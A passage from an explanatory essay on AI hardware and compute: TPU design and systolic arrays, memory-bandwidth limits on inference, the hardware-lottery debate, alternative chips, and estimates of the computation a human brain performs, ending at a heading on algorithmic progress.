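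GPUs use less energy on control than CPUs because many calculations share each instruction. If 32 calculations shared one instruction that took as much control energy as a CPU's, control would still use about 1 picojoule per calculation, roughly as much as the multiplication itself. On the first TPU, a single 12-byte instruction can keep the chip busy for thousands of clock cycles, so the control energy per calculation is nearly zero.

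Google started its Tensor Processing Unit project in 2013, after calculating that it would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip, which took 15 months to design, build and deploy. The chip only ran networks that Google had already trained on other machines. This let the designers use 8-bit integers for most of the work, since trained networks usually tolerate the rounding. An 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one.

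### A systolic array, step by step

Reading the TPU's own on-chip memory still takes much more energy than arithmetic. To reduce these reads, the chip multiplies matrices with a systolic array, a grid of cells that pass numbers to their neighbours on each clock cycle. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (Chowdhury, Silvestri and Vella, 2019) describes the procedure formally, but a grid of four cells is enough to show how it works.

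Take a unit with two inputs and weights of 0.5 and 0.1, and a second unit with weights of 1 and 2. The grid has a column for each unit and a row for each input, so every cell holds one weight. After loading the weights, the chip feeds in two examples from the left, (2, 3) and (4, 1). The first number of each example goes to the top row, and the second number goes to the bottom row one tick later. At every tick, a cell does the following:

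1. It multiplies the number arriving from the left by its own weight.
2. It adds the sum arriving from the cell above, if there is one.
3. It passes the new sum down and the number from the left on to the right.

| Tick | Top left (weight 0.5) | Top right (weight 1) | Bottom left (weight 0.1) | Bottom right (weight 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | | | |
| 2 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 | |
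| 3 | | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.1 | 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 |
| 4 | | | | 4 + 1 × 2 = 6 |

The answers that come out at the bottom are 1.3 and 8 for the first example, and 2.1 and 6 for the second. The chip read each input once but used it twice, and it never sent the half-finished sums back to memory.

The first TPU has a grid of 256 × 256 = 65,536 cells, so it can use each input 256 times. A batch of B examples takes B + 510 ticks to pass through. With one example, each cell works for one tick out of 511, while with 5,000 examples each cell works 91% of the time. The chip can start new work while the old work drains out of the grid, unless the next layer needs results that aren't ready yet. Small matrices also leave cells idle. A layer with 64 units would use only a quarter of the columns.

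H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described systolic arrays in the late 1970s. According to *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017), the TPU was the first commercially successful processor built around one. So the design was available for more than thirty years before a popular algorithm needed enough matrix multiplication to justify it.

Jouppi and colleagues found that the TPU ran Google's networks about 15 to 30 times as fast as an Nvidia K80 GPU or an Intel CPU of the same period, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The chip's own designers made these measurements, and the task suited it well. Users needed quick responses, which kept the GPU from working on large batches, and the GPU's peak speed was for floating-point numbers, not 8-bit integers. A rougher comparison on a lecture slide from Stanford CS149 (2025), a course on parallel computing,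 puts a GPU at about 10 times a CPU's efficiency and a chip like the TPU at about 20 times. The gap between GPUs and TPUs has probably narrowed, because Nvidia has put small matrix-multiplying units in its GPUs since 2017.

A tenfold or twentyfold gain gives much more physical compute for the same electricity bill, but designers can't get it twice by the same method, because once control takes up only 2% of a chip, removing that 2% won't help much.

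### Waiting for memory

A program can't finish before the chip has done all the arithmetic, or before it has moved all the data. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook about TPUs, uses these limits to estimate running times. If the chip can calculate and move data at the same time, then at best

time = the larger of (operations / peak speed) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

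Dividing the peak speed by the memory bandwidth gives the number of operations a program has to do per byte to keep the chip busy. For TPUs working on 16-bit numbers, it has roughly quadrupled:

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (billion bytes per second) | Operations per byte needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 46 | 600 | 77 |
| TPU v3 | 123 | 900 | 137 |
| TPU v4 | 275 | 1,228 | 224 |
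| TPU v5p | 459 | 2,765 | 166 |
| TPU v7 | 2,300 | 7,370 | 312 |

A language model does far less than this when it generates text for one user. To produce each token, the chip has to read every weight used for that token. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so it does one operation per byte. The TPU v7 therefore runs at 1/312, or about 0.3%, of its peak speed. Its peak is 50 times that of the TPU v2, but it generates text for one user only 12 times as fast, because bandwidth has grown twelvefold.

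As in training, batching recovers much of the lost speed. If 32 people use the model at once, the chip does 32 operations per byte and reaches about 10% of its peak. Up to roughly 312 users, each extra person adds almost no time per step, so the cost per token could in principle fall about 300-fold without changing the chip or the model.

But batching doesn't make the answer arrive sooner. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, works through a model with 200 billion weights, spread over 32 TPU v4 chips. The weights take up 400 billion bytes, or 12.5 billion per chip. Generating each token requires reading them all, which takes about 10 milliseconds, so no user can get more than about 100 tokens per second, however few people share the chips. Splitting the weights among more chips would shorten the reading time, until communication delays between chips became the limit.

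Memory also limits batching. A transformer stores some numbers for every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Users can share the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer. Long conversations can therefore fill the memory before the batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. How To Scale Your Model estimates that a TPU v5e with a full memory needs 19 milliseconds to add one token to each reply, or nearly ten seconds for a reply of 512 tokens.

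Training on existing text mostly avoids the memory bandwidth problem, as does reading a user's question, because the chip can process thousands of tokens together. But when developers train a model by trial and error, the model has to write out its attempts token by token, so memory bandwidth can slow down this kind of training too.

In some cases, then, memory limits speed more than arithmetic does. To reach its peak speed, the first TPU had to do about 1,350 multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every byte of weights it read. Four of the six networks that Jouppi and colleagues tested did only 64 to 200, so the chip's peak FLOP/s greatly overstated how fast it could run them. The network with the fewest could reach only about 5% of peak. They estimated that giving the chip the GPU's faster memory would have tripled its actual speed without adding arithmetic units.

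In January, Ma and Patterson (2026) wrote in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models. They wanted designers to put memory closer to the arithmetic units and to stack flash memory for about ten times the capacity. In April, Google announced separate chips for training and for running models, the TPU 8t and TPU 8i. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) describe both in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*. The 8i has three times as much on-chip memory as the 8t and about 30% more bandwidth. By their figures, it must still do about 1,170 operations per byte read from memory to reach its peak speed for 4-bit numbers. With 4-bit weights, each user contributes four operations per byte, so it would take around 290 users to keep the chip busy.

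Rounding a model's weights from 16 bits to 4 can make it write up to four times as fast for one user, if it still works well afterwards. Methods for rounding weights without ruining the model are algorithms, so better algorithms can ease this limit too.

### Machines built for logic

People had built special hardware for AI long before the TPU. In the 1970s, researchers at MIT designed computers to run Lisp, a programming language McCarthy had invented in 1958 and many AI researchers used. A Lisp program works with words and lists as well as numbers, and the type of an item often isn't known until the program runs. An ordinary computer needed extra instructions to check the type. Lisp machines attached a few bits to each item in memory to show its type, and the hardware checked those bits while it did the calculation.

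Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold computers designed to run Lisp in the 1980s, largely to organisations building expert systems like Mycin. The machines ran Lisp well, and many programmers loved them. But by the late 1980s ordinary workstations could run Lisp about as fast for much less money, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation Computer project, a ten-year plan on which it spent roughly $400 million. The planners expected that a machine that could draw logical conclusions very quickly from a large store of knowledge would be able to translate languages and hold conversations. They measured speed in logical inferences per second. An inference means applying a rule, such as "if Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carl's parent, Ann is Carl's grandparent". By 1992 the project's engineers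 had working parallel computers with hundreds of processors, but none could converse or translate as the planners had hoped.

Both efforts support McCarthy's point that a faster machine doesn't help people who lack the right program. The engineers largely achieved their goal of running logic and Lisp quickly, but that didn't give the programs common sense. Specialised AI hardware isn't always a bad bet. Google designed the TPU for networks that were already useful and too expensive to run, whereas the Japanese planners chose their hardware before anyone had shown that enough logic would produce the abilities they wanted.

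### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, worries that a good idea can fail because the available hardware and software don't suit it. She uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea succeeds because it fits the machines people have rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

She argues that this was once less of a danger because most people used general-purpose processors that kept getting faster. Designing a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million, and ordinary processors might catch up soon afterwards. For example, a chip five times as fast as an ordinary one keeps its lead for about 4.6 years if ordinary chips double in speed every two years. If the design takes three of those years, less than two are left to sell it. When ordinary processors improve more slowly, specialising pays off for longer.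 Companies then build chips for the algorithms that already make money, which makes unusual algorithms relatively more expensive to try.

Hooker's main historical example is the neural network. She calls the arrival of GPUs a hardware fluke and says it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with many layers on CPUs. Lee and colleagues measured GPUs as only about four times as fast as well-programmed CPUs, and if that is right, her claim is too strong. Hooker also lists the Ring Array Processor of 1989 among machines designed for logic programming, but its builders designed it to run neural networks for speech recognition. So some researchers did have suitable hardware, although it was rare, slow by later standards and hard to program.

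### What happened to capsule networks

Her modern example is the capsule network, which Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in its best-known form in 2017. An ordinary unit outputs one number, while a capsule outputs a list of numbers that together describe one thing in the picture, such as a nose. The list can be treated as an arrow in space. The arrow's length represents the probability that the nose is there, and its direction represents the nose's position, size and angle.

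Each capsule then predicts what the larger object should look like. A nose capsule and a mouth capsule might both predict a face at the same place and angle. When predictions agree like this, the network strengthens the connections from both capsules to the face capsule, and it repeats this adjustment a few times for every picture. Researchers hoped that such a network would recognise a face from a new angle without seeing thousands of examples.

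*Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes the trouble its authors had running capsules on accelerators. Capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs, but GPUs and TPUs depend on a small set of carefully tuned routines, none of which did what capsules required. The best practical method was to build each step from standard routines, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Programs that generate new routines automatically were unreliable. On an ordinary convolution, one of them searched for an hour and produced code eight times slower than it should have been.

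Much of this trouble came from software, not the chips. For one capsule routine, automatic search took about 17 minutes to find code that beat a handwritten version. In a Princeton student project, *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) made capsule training 2.2 times as fast on a GPU by generating special routines for it. These results suggest that capsules are inconvenient to run, but not impossible.

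Capsule networks also had a problem that faster hardware wouldn't have fixed. For *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues trained 121 versions and looked at which connections they used. The connections are supposed to change with the picture, but in the middle layers they hardly did. In one design with 16 capsules in each layer, an average of only seven in the third layer and six in the fourth ever became active. The researchers traced this to the training method, which sends almost no correction back to some capsules, so they never learn. The best capsule network the researchers knew of classified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while the best ordinary networks and transformers managed about 90%.

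This makes capsules a poor example of a good idea that lost because of hardware. Someone could reply that if capsules had been easy to run, thousands of researchers would have tried them and one might have fixed the training, but almost any failed idea can be defended this way. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know what would have happened on different machines.

### How strong is the effect?

A good algorithm can run much more slowly if it fits the chip badly. EfficientNet, a family of image networks, needs relatively few operations for its accuracy. But Lavin (2024) found that it used only 5–8% of a GPU's peak arithmetic, while a network he designed together with its GPU code used 47–55%. EfficientNet would therefore have to do about an eighth of the operations to finish in the same time. A new algorithm that gets 5% utilisation where the old one gets 50% needs a tenfold compute-equivalent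 gain to match it. Researchers who test the new algorithm with little compute could easily conclude that it doesn't work.

But developers still adopt methods that suit their chips badly, because the results are good enough to justify the inefficiency. Writing one token at a time leaves most of an accelerator idle when the batch is small. Ma and Patterson point out that long chains of reasoning and networks split into many experts increase the demand for memory, while chip designers have increased arithmetic speed faster than memory bandwidth.

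*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that transformers may be crowding out text diffusion, a method that starts with a noisy version of a whole passage and improves all of it over several steps. It says text diffusion lacks efficient hardware. However, Ma and Patterson find that diffusion mainly needs more arithmetic, which chip designers can supply relatively easily, and doesn't add to the pressure on memory. If they are right, present chips should suit text diffusion fairly well, and something else must explain why it is less popular.

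Algorithms also influence chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes this objection to Hooker and recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that doesn't exist yet, partly to create a market for it. Hooker herself predicted that chips would soon support the low-precision weights that researchers were already experimenting with, and the TPU 8t now has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, engineers chose the size of the TPU 8i's on-chip memory to fit the caches of reasoning models. This is also consistent with Hooker's account, since the algorithms that chipmakers design for are the ones that already have customers.

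I think the best reason to doubt a strong version of the hardware lottery is that matrix multiplication has so many uses. Google deployed the first TPU in 2015, two years before anyone published the transformer. At the time, the kind of network that had won the ImageNet contest made up only 5% of the chip's work. The later switch to transformers didn't require a different kind of accelerator. Chowdhury and colleagues also showed how to use matrix units for Fourier transforms, finding paths through graphs and multiplying very long integers, although their analysis ignores the low precision of real chips. Only quite unusual algorithms get no benefit from fast matrix multiplication. The brain may well run such an algorithm, so the hardware lottery could still matter for AGI.

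### Neuromorphic, analogue and wafer-scale chips

Neuromorphic chips work very differently from GPUs. They borrow features of the brain, such as keeping memory beside the processing or sending a signal only when something changes. In 2014 IBM's TrueNorth, with a million artificial neurons, picked out people and vehicles in live video on about 63 milliwatts, less than a small torch uses. In 2021 Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel reviewed results from their Loihi chip and found little benefit from converting ordinary layered networks to run on it. The large savings came from networks with feedback that used the exact timing of signals.

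IBM's NorthPole (2023) keeps all of a network's weights on the chip but uses ordinary digital arithmetic. It processed about 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia V100, a GPU made with a similar generation of manufacturing technology. In a later test, 16 NorthPole chips ran a 3-billion-weight language model in under a millisecond per token. Each chip holds only about 200 million bytes, so a model with a trillion 4-bit weights would need around 2,500 of them.

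Analogue chips do arithmetic physically, storing each weight as the conductance of a tiny device. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a wire add up, so a grid of devices multiplies a matrix without moving any weights. In 2023 Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM measured up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule on such a chip, while an H100's rated peak for 8-bit numbers is about 2.8 trillion per joule. They ran a speech network with 45 million weights on five chips, but it lost some accuracy because analogue devices are noisy. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights.

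Cerebras, an American company, makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, which manufacturers would normally cut into dozens of chips. Its memory sits next to the arithmetic units, so it spends much less time fetching a model's weights. In May 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Cerebras hardware running Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 2,522 tokens per second for one user, compared with 1,038 for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. An earlier Cerebras wafer ran a simulation of moving atoms 179 times as fast as the GPUs of Frontier, then among the fastest supercomputers. Each step of that simulation depends on the one before, so Frontier couldn't match that speed by using more GPUs.

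The newest wafer holds 44 billion bytes, and a model with 200 billion 16-bit weights would need ten of them. Ma and Patterson say that Cerebras and Groq both tried to do without separate memory chips, but had to add them later because language models soon outgrew their on-chip memory. Most of these results, though not the atom simulation or some of the Loihi work, came from running kinds of networks that researchers had already developed on conventional machines. They are good evidence that other hardware can run those networks faster or with less energy, but they don't show whether a different kind of chip would lead people to a better algorithm.

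## How much computation does a human-level mind need?

The human brain is the only system that everyone agrees is generally intelligent, so researchers have used it to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match a person. If that number were far beyond any machine people could build, hardware would prevent artificial general intelligence however good the software was. The claim that hardware makes it impossible is probably false if existing machines already reach that number.

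In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed estimates of how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He talked to more than 30 experts. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, but a better design might need far fewer.

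### Counting spikes

A neuron signals by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. The commonest method counts the spikes that arrive at synapses each second and multiplies by the arithmetic needed to imitate each arrival. These are Carlsmith's inputs, rounded to powers of ten:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
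| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second per neuron. Some neurons can fire that fast, but they can't all sustain that rate. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

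The low figure of one FLOP per spike treats a spike as a single addition, because its main effect is to raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The high figure of 100 FLOP also allows for this effect building up and fading over about 20 milliseconds, which one researcher estimates takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith thinks 100 FLOP would probably cover learning too, since simple models of how synapses change use only a few operations per spike.

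The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The least demanding model he considers, the activation function AlexNet used, would take about 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain if the computer applied it to every neuron a hundred times a second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. These estimates fall in the same range as those for the synapses.

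Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for a human-level mind, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But he describes his numbers as rough calculations in a field with no consensus, and he assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs.

### What would break the range

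Estimates based on counting spikes include no computation for a synapse while it is inactive. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one operation per update.

Neurons might also be much more complicated than the simple models of them. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and it needed seven layers to be accurate. Carlsmith calculates that running that network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10²¹ for a whole brain. But Beniaguev's team thought a smaller network might be as accurate. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. It's also unclear whether a system has to reproduce neurons' behaviour this exactly to have a human-level mind.

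The figure may also be lower, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity. In one study, about ten variables described most of the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A computer could store those variables without simulating each neuron.

The same method greatly overestimates the computing power of a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives an estimate of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. Neuroscientists can't yet say whether neurons are more like transistors or more like whole arithmetic units. They have had a wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations.

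### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec avoided the question of what neurons do by starting with a piece of nervous tissue whose job people roughly understood. The retina, at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement before it sends signals to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared it with robot vision programs:

1. A program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point.
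2. The retina does this for about a million points, ten times a second, which would take 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it would need 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

This is within Carlsmith's range, but the last step assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation for its size as the retina. The first step is also uncertain. Some recent neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire use at least 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. If each of the retina's million output cells needed its own network, the retina would take at least 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 10,000 times Moravec's figure for it. Carlsmith gives this method less weight than counting spikes.

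Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. By his measure, Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of a human brain's power when it beat Kasparov, and he found it plausible that Kasparov's brain applied its power to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But Stockfish plays at champion level on a 1994 processor that runs very roughly 100 million instructions per second, a millionth of Moravec's figure for the brain. By the same reasoning, Kasparov's efficiency would be one millionth. The computing power Deep Blue needed depended on its program, so it is poor evidence of how much Kasparov's brain has.

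In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. A FLOP isn't quite the same as an instruction, but his hardware forecast was about right by his own measure.

### Tim Dettmers and the energy limit

In 2015 Tim Dettmers, who researches ways to make neural networks run efficiently, estimated that matching the brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith attributes the high figure to the computation Dettmers included for dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals) and other parts of the cell.

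About five years later, Dettmers wrote that his view hadn't changed, and that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". Engineers can't build parts smaller than atoms, a chip can lose only so much heat through its surface, and signals can't travel faster than light. He expected perhaps a hundredfold improvement in hardware, and another factor of 10 to 100 from networks that split up better across chips. His definition of AGI rules out systems that make silly mistakes a competent person wouldn't make. If it allowed such mistakes, he would expect AGI much sooner.

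The low estimate for the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra is 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a tenth of his figure. If he is right about the brain, a single human-level mind would need more than one of the world's largest clusters. That would be enormously expensive, but it no longer sounds physically impossible, unless delays between chips stop them from working as one mind.

Physics can also limit the brain's own computation. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, equal to kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. Carlsmith cites a limit of 1.6 × 10²² calculated by Anders Sandberg, but that calculation uses too small a value for the minimum energy.

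Ordinary digital arithmetic erases many bits per operation. If each FLOP erased even ten bits, the brain's energy budget would allow only 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, less than Dettmers's figure. This doesn't quite refute him, because a digital computer might need many operations to imitate a process that erases very few bits in a neuron. The brain is probably also far below the limit, since it spends much of its energy on moving signals.

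### One gaming card

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks a human-level AGI could run on much less computation. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) gave a 75% probability that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023, with an RTX 4090, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He gave 85% that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. By "human-level" he means as good at inventing science and technology as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimates assume that people have known how to build such a system for about three years.

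Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count but thinks 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 spikes per second are better guesses, with one FLOP per spike. He argues that simulating neurons is an inefficient way to get what they compute. For example, a laptop takes vastly longer to multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator than by multiplying them directly. Byrnes would reduce the estimate by perhaps a factor of 100 for this reason, though he admits he has no justification for that number. In December 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console with a 3 MHz processor. A nearly perfect emulator needed a 3 GHz PC, but emulators good enough for playing the games had run on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s.

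He concludes that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly the speed of the card, is a very conservative upper bound. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run AGI on a home computer from 1995.

Memory is the weaker part of his argument. Byrnes guessed that an adult brain stores about 10 billion bytes of useful information:

- GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could probably be compressed to 100 billion bytes.
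- He thinks it holds about 100 times as much of the kind of knowledge found in text as any person does, which leaves 1 billion bytes for the person.
- About a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold 10 billion.

The card can read 10¹² bytes per second, so it could go through everything the person knows 100 times a second.

In June 2024 he raised the figure to 100 billion bytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. That is more than the card's own memory of 24 billion bytes, and reading all 100 billion would take a tenth of a second. He also conceded that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs for learning, which may be much larger. He didn't change his probabilities, because he thinks most memories are unused at any moment and the program wouldn't have to read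 them.

One reader replied that a network as large as the brain's would need to read about 10¹⁴ bytes per second from memory, which would take the bandwidth of 100 GPUs. Batching wouldn't help someone running only one mind. The network's connections are also so sparse that most of a GPU's arithmetic would be multiplying by zero. The reader estimated that hardware built around dense matrices would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

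The objection assumes that the program has to resemble the brain synapse by synapse, which Byrnes denies. Neither side can show what the right program looks like. Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with far more hardware. His estimate is therefore about what a gaming card could run if people understood intelligence well, not about what the first AGI will run on.

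### From running a mind to training one

People have to learn skills such as calculus and contract writing, and the brain's speed also gives a rough figure for how much computation that learning takes. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would do about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025.

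| Estimate for the brain (FLOP/s) | Thirty years of learning (FLOP) | GPT-4, in human lifetimes | Grok 4, in human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (Carlsmith, low) | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith, middle) | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ (Carlsmith, high) | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Neither model could do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. If Carlsmith's range is right, xAI used more arithmetic than a person's brain does by the age of 30 and produced something less general. In that case, developers may have enough hardware and lack only the brain's learning algorithm. On Dettmers's figure, they are still short of hardware by a factor of 2,000.

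Byrnes points out that brains and current AI also differ in how much computation learning takes compared with working. Raising a person to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of adult work. For AI, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy estimated the same ratio at several hundred million. One explanation is that a brain of human size would ideally learn for millions of years but dies long before then. Byrnes doubts that this is the main reason and doesn't claim to have a better one.

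### Is the shortfall in algorithms?

The comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years before any child began learning. A fairer estimate might include the computation done by evolution, which would make the total vastly larger.

But evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 million bytes. That is too little to specify the strength of each of 10¹⁴ synapses. It could specify the brain's layout, its learning rules and some instincts, and a developer would call most of that an algorithm. So if evolution supplied what current AI lacks, developers are still missing an algorithm that may be fairly short.

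A short algorithm can take a lot of computation to find, as the search in AIXI shows. The evolution objection therefore supports the discovery claim but offers little support for the impossibility claim. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out the brain's inherited design with some trial and error. Others think evolution's tuning is too intricate for that.

FLOP may also be the wrong unit. A synapse stores a number and uses it in the same place, while a GPU has to fetch its numbers from memory. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a human brain, he didn't have the 10,000 trillion bytes needed to store the synapses, so his program regenerated them at every step. A cluster could exceed the brain's FLOP/s and still have too little memory to run a similar algorithm, in which case hardware would be a limit even though the table doesn't show it.

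Language models also learn from far more text than people do. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words every day for 30 years would take in about 330 million words, or roughly 440 million tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, nearly 700 times as many, and newer models on trillions.

One reply to Byrnes treats this as a trade-off. On this view, total training compute is what mostly matters, and the brain spends its share on a huge network and little data, while developers do the opposite because they have plenty of text. But this doesn't fit the scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

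error = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. A network with as many weights and as much training text as GPT-3 should have an error of about 2.0. With 440 million tokens, the last term alone is about 1.56, so the error can't fall below 3.25 no matter how many weights or how much arithmetic we add.

This is probably the best evidence in the comparison that algorithms are part of the shortfall, because it doesn't depend on how many FLOP/s the brain performs. But the DeepMind researchers fitted their formula to networks that saw each passage about once, and nobody has tested it on anything like an infinite network. People also learn by seeing, touching and acting, so words are only part of their data. Still, people who are blind from birth learn to talk and reason well, so large amounts of visual data can't be essential.

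A better algorithm exists, but developers may not need it. They have much more text than any person could read, and a wasteful algorithm on a large enough machine might reach the same abilities.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons like these to forecast transformative AI, which she defines as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimates how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for the training.

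For the first step she used several biological quantities, or anchors, and gave each a weight:

- The computation in a human lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently, got 5%.
- All the computation done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, got 10%.
- Three anchors got 65% between them. They assume a neural network that runs at roughly the brain's speed and use scaling laws to estimate its training. They differ in how long the network has to act before it finds out how well it did.
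- An anchor based on the size of the genome got 10%.

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of these were too low. She put most of the weight on anchors that gave estimates of 10³⁰ FLOP or more, and her median date was about 2050.

Yudkowsky criticized the method in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. His main objection is that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs doesn't indicate how much the other needs. He points out that the brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that AGI would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also argues that the compute needed for AGI depends on how well people understand intelligence, so it can't be determined in advance from biology. Moravec had already used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict, wrongly, that human-level machines would arrive by about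 2010.

Karnofsky replied that the anchors are more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year. This is a fair defence of the evolution anchor, because a search that copied evolution would presumably work with enough compute. But a bound of 10⁴¹ FLOP is too loose to be much use, because it is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the compute that xAI used for Grok 4.

By 2026, developers had trained models with far more computation than the lifetime anchor. GPT-4 used 20 times Carlsmith's middle figure without becoming generally intelligent, so matching the brain's arithmetic isn't enough with current algorithms. The larger anchors remain untested. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would be 2,000 times the size of Grok 4's, so someone who trusts those anchors can still say that developers lack the hardware, or the money to buy it.

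Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result about every two to three years. Most later measurements for language models have shown faster progress. In 2022 she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040. Her reasons included continued progress in deep learning and a lower bar for what would count as transformative, which was now AI that could automate AI research, but they did not include a new estimate of the brain's computation.

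## How much of the progress came from better algorithms?

Computers and algorithms have improved together, so the cleanest way to measure each one's share of the progress is to change one and keep the other fixed, by running a new program at the speed of an old machine or an old program on a new machine. People have done this for chess programs and for one of the earliest neural networks. For language models, most estimates come from statistics on whichever models companies happened to release, and they range from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold yearly reduction in the compute needed for the same performance.

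### New chess programs at old speeds

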